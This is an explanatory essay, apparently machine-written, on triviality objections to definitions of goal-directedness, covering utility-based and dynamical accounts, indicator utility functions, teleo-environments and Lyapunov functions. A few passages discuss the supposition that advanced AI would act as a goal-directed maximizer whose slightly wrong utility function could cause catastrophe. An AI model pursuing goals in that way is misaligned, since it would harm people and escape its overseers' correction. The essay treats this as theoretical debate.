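# Triviality objections to definitions of goal-directedness

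## What a triviality objection to a definition of goal-directedness says

Goal-directedness is the property of acting or developing toward some outcome. A salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched and a person saving for a house seem to have it, while a puddle drying in the sun seems to lack it. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have tried to define goal-directedness, and critics often respond with a triviality objection, which is that everything satisfies the proposed definition, or that so many things do that satisfying it means nothing.

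A definition of goal-directedness is meant to separate systems that have goals from those that do not, and to identify the goal of a system that has one. Mid-twentieth-century biologists needed the separation because they wanted to attribute purposes to organisms without attributing a plan to evolution itself. The mathematician Levine (2026) gives an example in *Math for AI Safety* that shows why identifying the goal matters. The same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, so it helps little to know only that the drone is pursuing something. Levine wants definitions precise enough to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or to show that it has none.

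Four examples come up often. A stone falls to the ground. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warm enough. A ball released on the side of a valley rolls until it comes to rest at the bottom. A mouse in a maze smells cheese and runs to it. Most people would say that the mouse has a goal and the stone doesn't, but would hesitate over the thermostat. The ball is a difficult case because, like the mouse, it reaches the same place from many starting points.

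### The vocabulary

Definitions that tie goals to utility use terms from decision theory. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) sets these out in a general form. At each step, a system receives an input and returns an output. Its *history* is the record of inputs and outputs so far. A thermostat's history might be: cold, heating on; cold, heating on; warm, heating off. A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after each possible history. "Heating on whenever the latest reading is cold, otherwise off" is a policy. Turning toward the smell of cheese with probability 0.8 and away with probability 0.2 is also a policy. A policy also covers histories that never happen, so the thermostat's policy specifies what it would do in a room that never warmed up.

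A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes or histories, with higher numbers for those that are more preferred. For the mouse, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a function worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The mouse that turns toward the cheese 80 percent of the time then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always turns toward the cheese has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, so its policy maximizes expected utility. A utility function over whole histories can depend on more detail, for example by giving the thermostat one point for every step at which the room was warm.

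The *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it in a chosen programming language. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, because "write 01 five hundred times" produces them. A record of a thousand coin flips almost never has a description much shorter than the record. A programmer can write a policy or a utility function as a program, so these have description lengths too.

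The other set of terms comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A *state* is everything about a system at one moment that affects how it will move next; for the ball, that is its position and velocity. The *state space* is the set of all possible states, here every position paired with every velocity. An *attractor* is a set of states toward which a system moves from a surrounding range of starting states. A standard definition has three conditions: a system that starts inside the set stays inside it, a system that starts close enough to the set approaches it over time, and no smaller part of the set meets both conditions. The ball at rest on the valley floor is an attractor. A pendulum balanced exactly upside down would also stay put if nobody touched it, but it is not an attractor, because the slightest touch makes it fall and it does not settle there again. An attractor can also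 contain many states. For example, a pendulum clock settles into a steady swing, which is a loop of states.

The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system ends up at a given attractor. For the ball, these are the states in which it is inside the valley's rim and moving too slowly to roll over it. A *perturbation* is a disturbance to the system or its surroundings, such as nudging the ball or opening a window in the thermostat's room. *Robustness* means that the system keeps moving toward the same end after a perturbation.

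### Two families of account

Much of the work that starts from utility functions goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compared several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the thing's physical constitution and the laws of nature, as a cook does in foreseeing the effect of leaving a pot too long on the burner. A homelier case, from the earlier *Intentional Systems*, is the prediction that a certain branch will snap when the snow comes. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Chess players do this all the time. A typical position allows a great many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen have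 anything to recommend them, and the expectation that the opponent will pick one of those is usually right, whatever the opponent's physical make-up. (Between the two lies a design stance, from which one predicts that an alarm clock will ring at the set time because its makers built it to.)

Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system for which the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of behavior. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but he considered it an objective fact about the system whether the stance would succeed.

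A *stance-based account* turns this into a definition of goal-directedness: a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps an observer predict it. For MacDermott and colleagues, the mouse's choice of direction is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "this choice is optimizing that function" predicts it well. For Orseau and colleagues, the observer compares two kinds of description. One describes the system as a device, by giving its input-output rule directly, and the other describes it as an agent, by giving the function it optimizes. The observer then calculates how probable each description is given the behavior.

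*Dynamical accounts* define goal-directedness by how a system's state changes over time, independent of any observer. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Okasha (2022) traces this idea from the cybernetics of the 1940s to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who identified two marks of goal-directed systems. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence is the ability to stay on course through disturbances by making internal adjustments. *A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a related account, on which a living system is goal-directed to the extent that it compensates for perturbations in ways that maintain the conditions of its own existence.

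Faced with the mouse, a stance theorist asks how well "it wants the cheese" predicts the next turn. A dynamical theorist picks the mouse up, puts it down in another corner and watches whether it still gets there. The two tests will often agree, since a mouse that reliably gets there is also a mouse whose turns are easy to predict from the cheese. The disagreement is over what having a goal consists in, and it matters because the two accounts turn out to be trivial, if they are, for different reasons. (A separate tradition looks inside the system for a representation of the goal, and Okasha thinks it the more promising one for biology.)

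### The logic of the objection

A triviality objection says that a definition of goal-directedness gives every system a goal, even a stone. If the definition says that a system has a goal if and only if it meets some condition C, the objector gives a method for showing that any system meets C. For a utility-based definition, the method is to choose a utility function that rewards the system for doing exactly what it does. The objector can challenge an attractor-based definition just by pointing out how many systems settle into stable behavior.

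This result supports two objections. The first is that stones have no goals, so the stone is a counterexample and the definition is wrong. A defender can reject that intuition and say that stones do have goals, though very dull ones. The second objection, which does not need the intuition, is that a condition everything meets carries no information. If a fraction *p* of all systems meet a condition, learning that a given system meets it provides −log₂ *p* bits. That is one bit when half of all systems meet it, about 0.0014 bits when 999 in 1,000 do, and zero when all of them do. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an unfamiliar machine has a goal, in whatever sense the engineer cares about. If machines meet C whether or not they have goals in that sense, learning that this one meets C should leave the estimate at 30 percent. So a defender who grants that stones have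 goals avoids the counterexample but still cannot use the definition to learn anything about the mouse.

The figure for 999 in 1,000 shows why a few exceptions are not enough to save a definition from the objection. Replacing a yes-or-no verdict with a score is not enough either, because every system may get the top score. MacDermott and colleagues accept this as a constraint on their own work. They write that any proposed measure needs some way to avoid the result that every policy maximizes a utility function fitted only to that policy's behavior.

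### Universality, non-uniqueness and arbitrariness

Critics use the word "triviality" for three different objections. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make all three within a few paragraphs of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*.

*Universality* is the objection that a definition counts everything as goal-directed. Dennett raised it against the intentional stance, using the example of a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does, so the prediction succeeds. Dennett concluded that if the lectern is therefore an intentional system, "anything at all is," and he went on to look for something that would disqualify it. Abel and colleagues give the similar example of a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens, which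 an observer can describe as having that temperature as its goal.

*Non-uniqueness* is the charge that one system qualifies as goal-directed under many goals. It applies even to systems that everyone agrees have goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse is after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in the cheese, or an end to its hunger. If a list of propositions describes a goal, adding another proposition describes a slightly narrower goal, and it is hard to say what in the system's behavior would favor one list over the other. Researchers who try to infer goals from behavior have also long known of a degenerate case, a utility function that is zero everywhere. It fits every system, because every policy is optimal when all outcomes are worth the same.

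Experiments can rule out some candidate goals. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Light and oxygen levels around them normally vary together, so ordinary observation does not settle which one the plankton are tracking. Artificial lamps can vary the light independently of the oxygen, and Wright concluded that the plankton track light. But no experiment can distinguish between goals that call for the same behavior in every situation. Dennett accepted this. In his view, two rival interpretations may be about equally good and better than all others, and it is a fact about the system that they are.

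*Arbitrariness* is the charge that the verdict depends on a free choice. Before applying a definition, an observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to track, and what to count as a meaningful goal. Abel and colleagues call these decisions a reference frame, and argue that no verdict about agency is possible without one. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues, for example, can give the same mouse different scores in different frames. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the maze, and the mouse always turns left. Its score is how much better an observer can predict its turns by supposing that it is optimizing something than by guessing at random. For a single choice between two directions, the score lies between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.69. If the observer considers only goals about getting the cheese, the mouse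 scores 0, since neither wanting the cheese nor wanting to avoid it predicts that the mouse will always turn left. If the observer also allows goals about the mouse's own movements, "it wants to turn left" predicts every turn, and the mouse scores 0.69. To establish arbitrariness, a critic must also show that nothing about the mouse favors one set of variables over the other, because a choice made for a good reason is hardly arbitrary.

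A reply can answer one charge without answering the others. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so whatever it does is the best it can do. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero with respect to any utility function it cannot affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may answer the stone example. But the proof doesn't settle whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese. Okasha likewise lists two separate failures of the dynamical tradition: it has not managed to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, and it cannot single out "the" goal of a process. A theorist could fix either failure without fixing the other.

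The universality charge can also hold when the other does not. If someone defined a system's goal as doing exactly what it does, every system would have a goal, but only one. A theorist might answer the universality charge by requiring goals to have short descriptions, which would rule out the lectern's contrived desires. But the length of a description depends on the programming language it is written in, and someone has to choose that language.

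## Why any behavior can be said to maximize a utility function

Dennett's lectern can be described as wanting to do exactly what it does, and so can any other system. Mathematicians have turned this idea into a theorem about policies. The theorem holds even for an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, so further observation would not rule out such a description.

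### A utility function for a badly wired thermostat

Suppose a thermostat runs for two steps. At each step it reads "cold" or "warm" and then turns the heating on or off. An electrician has wired it by tossing coins. At the first step, it turns the heating off if the reading is cold and on if the reading is warm. At the second step, it turns the heating on unless the first reading was warm and the second was cold.

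A complete history consists of two readings and two actions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible histories. The *indicator utility function* gives 1 to a history if both actions are the ones the thermostat takes after those readings, and 0 to every other history. The function can be written as a table with a row for each of the four possible pairs of readings and a column for each of the four possible pairs of actions. Looking up the thermostat's two actions for each pair of readings shows which cell in that row gets a 1, and the other three get a 0.

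| Readings | on, on | on, off | off, on | off, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold, cold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cold, warm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| warm, cold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| warm, warm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row contains a single 1, and the badly wired thermostat always gets it. Its expected utility is therefore 1, the maximum, however likely each reading is. If the four pairs of readings are equally likely, a thermostat that behaves differently only when a cold reading follows a warm one scores 3/4. An ordinary working thermostat scores 0, the minimum, because its first action is always wrong by this function's standard.

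The same method works for any number of steps, though the table for *n* steps has 4ⁿ cells. For any deterministic policy π, let U = 1 for a history in which every action is the one π takes given the history up to that point, and let U = 0 for all other histories.

The policy π always maximizes U, though other policies may tie with it. If the room can never go from warm to cold, the thermostat that scored 3/4 now scores 1. The badly wired thermostat never turns the heating *on* in response to a first cold reading, so the table leaves out what it would do next. Policies that differ only in what they would do after an action they never take also get the same score.

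### From Dewey to the twitching robot

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) showed that artificial agents that maximize a reward signal share a characteristic pattern of behavior. Dewey would have liked a similar result for agents that maximize a utility function over their history of interaction, but none exists because that group includes every agent. For any given agent, Dewey defined a utility function that equals 1 if every action in the history matches what that agent would have done, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes this function behaves exactly as the original agent does.

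Dewey called the construction trivial. Finding the action with the highest utility requires looking up what the original agent would do and giving that action a 1. The utility function therefore contains a complete copy of the policy, and maximizing it adds nothing.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used the construction against a popular argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. A highly intelligent agent would notice such failures and fix any that people could exploit. People should therefore expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer, which many consider dangerous. Shah replied that every policy looks like an expected utility maximizer, so this expectation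 does not rule out any behavior.

Shah's version awards points step by step: U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. Over a run of fixed length, the actual policy earns a point at every step, and a policy that departs from it earns fewer points. But this version can fail for a machine that can end its own run. For example, a machine's policy might be to switch itself off at the first of a hundred steps, but to stay on if it is still running at a later step. It earns one point and stops. A machine that stays on throughout misses the first point but earns the other 99, so the actual policy doesn't maximize the total. Dewey's all-or-nothing version avoids this problem because a single wrong action brings the total to 0.

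Shah gives three examples of maximizers that seem to have no goal: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. Shah doesn't formally define goal-directedness and relies on the reader to agree about these cases. Most readers probably will, as long as they don't confuse the twitching robot with one that *wants* to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply, while the robot in the example just twitches. If its battery dies at noon, it maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to twitching until noon and then lying still.

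The example also bears on the fear that a powerful maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Shah considers functions that assign each history either 1 or 0. Such a function could be slightly wrong by assigning 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, which would not be catastrophic. The fear is reasonable for functions that get a broad feature of the world wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. But those functions are a small and unusual part of the whole range, and Shah argues that coherence does not imply that an agent has one of them.

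### The reward that suits everyone

A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed this out in 2000, in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. Any other constant reward has the same effect.

Zero reward is therefore always among the reward functions that would make an observed behavior optimal. It is useless because every policy is optimal under it, so it predicts nothing, whereas the indicator function predicts one policy perfectly only because someone copied that policy into it. Zero reward does cover policies that leave some actions to chance, such as that of the mouse that turns toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The indicator function as defined above does not.

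An obvious repair is to say that a system has a goal only if some utility function makes its policy the *only* optimal one. This excludes constant rewards. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also excludes them, because no system can affect a constant. But the repair excludes very little else, and there is now a proof of exactly how little.

### Which policies are uniquely optimal for something

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express part of Dennett's idea mathematically. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

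The observer then imagines a world for the system to act in, which McGregor and colleagues call a *teleo-environment*. At each step, this world receives the system's action and returns a sensor reading, along with a "success" or "nothing" signal that the system cannot see. The system's supposed goal is to maximize the probability of at least one success. The imagined world need not resemble the real one. It represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to bring about, so calling a policy optimal for a teleo-environment attributes both beliefs and a goal to the system. This gives the observer more freedom than researchers usually have in inverse reinforcement learning, where they take the environment as known and look only for the reward.

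The first result is that every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. The *doom environment*, in which success never occurs whatever the system does, is enough to prove this. Every policy has a success probability of 0 in it, so all policies tie for best, just as they do under zero reward.

The main theorem of McGregor and colleagues is that a policy is uniquely optimal (better than every other policy) for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves an action to chance.

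The proof that every deterministic policy qualifies uses a world built to fit the policy. As long as the system does what the policy would do, this world produces a random sensor reading at each step, and success occurs with probability 3/4. The first time the system does anything else, the world permanently turns into the doom environment.

A system that follows the policy gets endless chances to succeed. The probability that it fails at all of the first *n* steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks toward 0, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that departs from the policy keeps any success it has already had but gets no further chances. If it departs at its first action, it has had one chance and its success probability is 3/4. If it departs at its tenth action, it has had ten chances, and the probability that all of them failed is (1/4)¹⁰, or slightly less than one in a million.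 Departing only after one particular run of sensor readings lowers the success probability by even less, but still by more than zero, because every run of readings has some chance of occurring. The policy is uniquely optimal because any departure from it makes success less likely.

The figure of 3/4 is arbitrary, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work. A probability of 1 would not, because a system that was certain to have succeeded could then take any action and still tie for best. Policies would also tie if some reading could never occur, as in the room that never goes from warm to cold. McGregor and colleagues prove that, if the system has at least two actions to choose from, any world that singles out one policy must avoid both problems, at least for as long as the system follows that policy.

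The other half of the theorem is that a policy involving chance is never uniquely optimal. In any teleo-environment, the mouse that turns toward the cheese with probability 0.8 has a success probability equal to 0.8 times that of a mouse that always turns toward the cheese, plus 0.2 times that of a mouse that always turns away. If those two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the first mouse succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is worse than always turning toward the cheese. If both are 0.9, all three mice tie. A weighted average cannot be larger than every number that goes into it, so one of the other two mice always does at least as well as the first. For a policy that involves chance at many points, McGregor and colleagues pick one of those points, split the policy into two that differ only there, and apply the same arithmetic.

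This half of the theorem assumes that the system could have followed any policy. It can fail when the system's memory is limited, as McGregor and colleagues show with a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a puzzle from game theory. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to turn off at the second, but has no memory and so cannot tell how many exits have gone by. Always continuing never works, and always exiting means leaving at the first exit. A driver who continues with probability *p* at each exit succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Tossing a fair coin at every exit is therefore uniquely best among policies that need no memory. The averaging argument does not apply, because mixing "always continue" and "always exit" would mean tossing a coin once and sticking to the result, which this driver could not remember.

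Requiring unique optimality therefore fails badly as a repair to the definition. It still counts the badly wired thermostat as goal-directed, along with the twitching robot if its twitches follow a fixed pattern, but it excludes a mouse that sometimes hesitates. It also counts the stone as goal-directed, because when a system has only one available policy, that policy is uniquely optimal for every task.

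McGregor and colleagues call the result, in a sense, a no-go theorem. If systems may have any goal and any beliefs, determinism is the only special feature in the behavior of those that act optimally toward a goal, so a test of behavior could detect no other. McGregor and colleagues describe this as a challenge for methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, which try to tell agents from devices by their behavior.

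They don't claim that the goals they construct explain anything. In effect, the system believes that it must act exactly as it does or lose its chance of success, and they doubt that such a belief would ever help us understand a real agent. Their framework lists the beliefs and goals that are consistent with a policy but does not rank them, so it leaves out Dennett's claim that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on memory and computation, like the driver's, may help rank these beliefs and goals.

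### What the axioms rule out once the outcomes are fixed

Expected utility theory still has content. Its best-known theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, starts from an agent's preferences over *lotteries*, such as a 30 percent chance of one outcome and a 70 percent chance of another. The theorem has four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. And if the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing a third lottery into both in the same proportion does not change that preference. If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function over outcomes for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

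The axioms rule out many preferences once the outcomes are specified. Suppose a parent has one sweet and two children, and the outcomes are "Ann gets the sweet" and "Ben gets the sweet". The parent is indifferent between these but would rather toss a coin than hand the sweet to either child. No utility function over the two outcomes fits those preferences, because the expected utility of the toss is an average of two equal numbers and cannot be higher than either.

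The violation disappears if "Ann gets the sweet after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the sweet because her parent chose her" are different outcomes, because the parent can then prefer the first. Any choice can be made to fit the axioms this way if the outcomes include enough detail. Shah takes this to its limit by treating a whole history of the universe as a single outcome. In a deterministic world, an observer then sees only that the agent chose one history over others, and can always rank the chosen history highest. Whether the axioms constrain behavior depends on rules for which outcomes count as different, and the axioms do not include such rules.

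It also doesn't follow that every system maximizes every utility function. The working thermostat scores 0 on the function built for the broken one, and most machines don't maximize the number of steps at which the room is warm. The claim that a system "maximizes some utility function" is trivial only because it doesn't specify which function.

The argument about advanced AI has another weakness, unrelated to the indicator function. Its first premise is that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless its behavior fits expected utility theory, and writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" in support. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem establishes this premise.

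### Is there still a connection between coherence and goals?

In a reply on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ronny Fernandez accepted that Shah's argument was sound. But he thought it missed that, although an observer can trivially describe a system as maximizing expected utility, it isn't trivial that this is the *best* way to describe it.

Fernandez imagines two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other contains a model of the world, works out the consequences of each movement the robot could make, and picks the movement with the highest utility, according to a function that gives 1 to whatever the robot's twitches actually bring about. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. With a chess program it is the other way round. A person could predict its next move by working through its code by hand, but would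 usually do better to ask which move is likely to win. Fernandez concludes that a system *seems* goal-directed to an observer whose best way of predicting it is to treat it as a maximizer of expected utility. It *is* goal-directed, more or less, if the shortest program that predicts it works in that way. (The shortest program depends on the programming language, which Fernandez admits is awkward.)

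The badly wired thermostat supports the first part of this. To write down its indicator function, an observer needs all the information in its policy, and must then add an instruction to choose the action with the highest score. Describing the thermostat this way therefore takes more work than stating its policy and has no benefit.

However, the reply doesn't connect goal-directedness to coherence. The twitching robot is perfectly coherent, but it is not goal-directed by Fernandez's own test. The test distinguishes it from the chess program by how briefly someone can describe each as a maximizer, and none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concerns brevity. So the reply leaves Shah's conclusion intact and replaces the failed definition with a stance-based one.

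Shah objected that many people without technical training have no better way to predict a laptop than to assume it is pursuing a goal. This objection is fair when applied to what seems goal-directed to a particular person, but it is weaker against the shortest-program test, which does not depend on what anyone knows about laptops. But that test needs a way to tell whether a program predicts a system *by treating it as a maximizer*. The shortest program that predicts a chess engine may be the engine's own code. If that code searches possible moves for one that wins, the engine seems to pass. Another program might produce the same moves from a compact set of rules about positions, without search or a utility function. It is unclear whether an engine would pass if its shortest description took that form.

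*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, grants that any behavior is consistent with coherence, so coherence does not logically require goals. But the group's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) maintains that coherence arguments still imply pressure on agents to become goal-directed. It argues that whatever an agent cares about, it does best to give those things consistent values and maximize the expected total.

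In a standard example of this pressure, an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it pays to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, which leaves it where it began but three pennies poorer. If it cares about money, it has a reason to change its preferences. The twitching robot has no such reason, because there is nothing it wants and fails to get. Shah agreed that the argument works if the agent already cares about things, which probably have to be fairly simple, but replied that this assumes goal-directedness from the start.

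The assumption may still be reasonable for many systems. Natural selection works against animals that waste energy running in circles, and developers often train AI systems by rewarding them for the results they achieve. Either process gives an observer reason to expect behavior aimed at outcomes in the world. But that reason comes from knowing the system's history, and a proof that the system maximizes some utility function would not replace it.

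## Why having an attractor proves little

Dynamical accounts seem to escape the indicator-function objection because they don't mention utility. The best-known early account of this kind grew out of wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their ideas about purpose to that work.

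### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined purpose without looking at how an object works. Behavior is any change in an object relative to its surroundings. It is active if the object supplies the energy, so swimming is active but the flight of a thrown ball is not. Active behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful by this definition. A clock is not, even though people make clocks for a purpose, because it moves toward no final condition.

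They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which an object keeps correcting its course based on its error, the gap between its present state and the goal. A torpedo that drifts to the left of its target steers right. A snake strikes with a purpose but doesn't correct its strike, which is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles.

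The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a perfectly still object exhibits "behavior" if the things around it are moving. He also noticed that Rosenblueth and colleagues never explain "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and anything that stops moving stands in some relation to whatever is nearby. If a car runs out of fuel beside an oak tree, it has powered its own motion and reached a final condition at a definite distance from the oak. The oak fails to count as its goal only because nobody would interpret the drive that way. Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves called their definition of purposeful behavior "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", though they thought the concept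 useful enough to keep.

The feedback requirement excludes the car, because the car's distance from the oak never affected its steering. But the requirement excludes less if feedback is defined loosely. In Taylor's paraphrase, an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behavior act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. A marble rolling up the side of a bowl fits that description, because the higher it climbs, the harder gravity pushes it back toward the middle. The original essay could exclude the marble either because it receives no signal from the bottom of the bowl or because its behavior is passive.

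Replying to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener stood by their decision to judge purpose from behavior. In a passage that opens *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if a mechanism were driving instead of a person. But they dropped the requirement that purposeful behavior be active, and accepted a compass needle as an example. That made Taylor's complaint harder to answer. A magnetic field pulls the needle back to north after a knock, and if the needle has a purpose, it is hard to deny that the marble has one too.

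### The equilibrium problem

Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence, do not exclude the marble either, since it reaches the bottom of the bowl from any direction and returns there after a push. A pendulum with friction does the same when gusts of wind disturb it. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel's model case was the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90 percent water, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on how much the blood already contains. By the two marks alone, that system is no more goal-directed than the marble. Nagel saw that calling every such case goal-directed would not solve the problem, because the label "would apply to well nigh all processes" and so would be superfluous.

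Nagel therefore required the variables that govern the system to be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment does not restrict the values of the others at that moment. Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure, and Bedau tries several readings of it and finds a counterexample to each. Requiring two independent variables excludes an ideal pendulum but admits one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent *restoring* forces excludes the rubber-band pendulum but admits one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces excludes all these pendulums, but it also excludes the blood, because in a healthy animal the restoring forces balance the disturbing ones.

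Nagel's last version required that this balance come from the system's own organization and not just from laws of nature. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce its steam supply. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replied that the marble depends on organization too, since nothing would bring it back if the bowl had no sides.

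Bedau concluded that the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nothing, not because it is too simple. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the same motion would benefit the animal and be part of a goal-directed system. This explains the intuition about the marble, but it abandons the dynamical account, because goal-directedness now depends on something besides how the state moves. It also implies, oddly, that a thermostat left on in an abandoned house is no longer goal-directed because it benefits no one, even though it works exactly as it did before the owners moved out.

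### Ashby's argument that every machine selects

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, willingly accepted the conclusion that Nagel wanted to avoid. In "Principles of the Self-Organizing System" (1962), Ashby argued that every isolated system with fixed, determinate laws moves toward equilibrium. Since most of its states are not equilibria, the system leaves many states and stays in only a few, which is a kind of selection. The states it stays in look adapted because its own laws don't move it out of them.

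Ashby's example was a computer whose store is full of digits. The computer repeatedly takes two of them, multiplies them, and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. An even number times an odd number is even, so even digits gradually replace the odd ones. Zero times anything is zero, so zeros then replace the other even digits. Someone who arrived late would find only zeros, which are well suited to surviving multiplication. Ashby thought the same was true of organisms. If we divide a system at equilibrium into two parts and call one the organism and the other the environment, the organism will survive whatever this environment does to it, because otherwise the system would not be at equilibrium.

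The store does not always fill with zeros. If it starts with only ones, it will contain only ones forever, and an observer who arrived later would find the ones just as well adapted. Their adaptation consists only in the digits having stopped changing. Ashby also gives no reason to draw the line between organism and environment in one place rather than another, so a randomly chosen half of the store could count as the organism just as well as any other part.

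Part of the claim has a short proof if the machine has a finite number of states. Suppose it has a million, and a fixed rule assigns each state a successor. Within a million steps the machine must return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. (An equilibrium is a cycle of one state.) If someone picks each successor at random, an average of only about 1,250 of the million states lie on cycles. The machine visits each of the others at most once.

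Ashby set aside one exception as an extreme case. If each state also has exactly one predecessor, every state lies on a cycle and the machine selects nothing. A rule picked at random almost never has this property, but the laws of mechanics without friction do, so the present state of a set of colliding billiard balls fixes their past as well as their future. Ashby's argument is therefore strong for systems that lose energy to their surroundings but weak for isolated systems, the kind he stated it for.

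### A utility function for a marble

So far the objection has relied on examples. To make it as general as the indicator function argument, an objector needs a way to write down a utility function for any system that settles. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov provided one in 1892, in his work on stability.

Take a marble in a shallow bowl with friction. Let *x* be its distance to the right of the bottom and *v* its velocity to the right. Gravity pushes it back in proportion to *x*, and friction slows it in proportion to *v*. With convenient units, *x* changes at the rate *v*, and *v* changes at the rate −*x* − *v*. Now consider the quantity

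L = x² + xv + v².

L is zero when the marble is at rest at the bottom and positive in every other state, because it equals (x + v/2)² + ¾v². To see how it changes, take the terms one at a time:

- x² changes at the rate 2xv.
- xv changes at the rate v² + x(−x − v), or v² − x² − xv.
- v² changes at the rate 2v(−x − v), or −2xv − 2v².

These add up to −x² − xv − v², which is −L. L therefore always falls at a rate equal to its value. If the marble starts from rest at *x* = 1, L starts at 1 and drops to about 0.37 after one unit of time and about 0.007 after five. A function like L, which is lowest at a rest state and falls along every trajectory near it, is a *Lyapunov function*.

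If we define the marble's utility as −L, the marble looks like an agent. Its utility rises steadily from −1 toward the maximum of 0, as if it were acting at every moment to make itself better off, and it stops when no improvement is possible.

Many other systems have such a function too. Lyapunov showed that a rest state with such a function is stable, and later mathematicians proved the converse. If a smoothly moving system returns to a rest state from all nearby starting points, and stays near it on the way, that state has a Lyapunov function. If the system settles quickly enough, one such function is its squared distance from the rest state, added up over its whole future. This total falls as time passes because it no longer includes the part that is over. For the marble, with x² + v² as the squared distance, the total is 1.5x² + xv + v².

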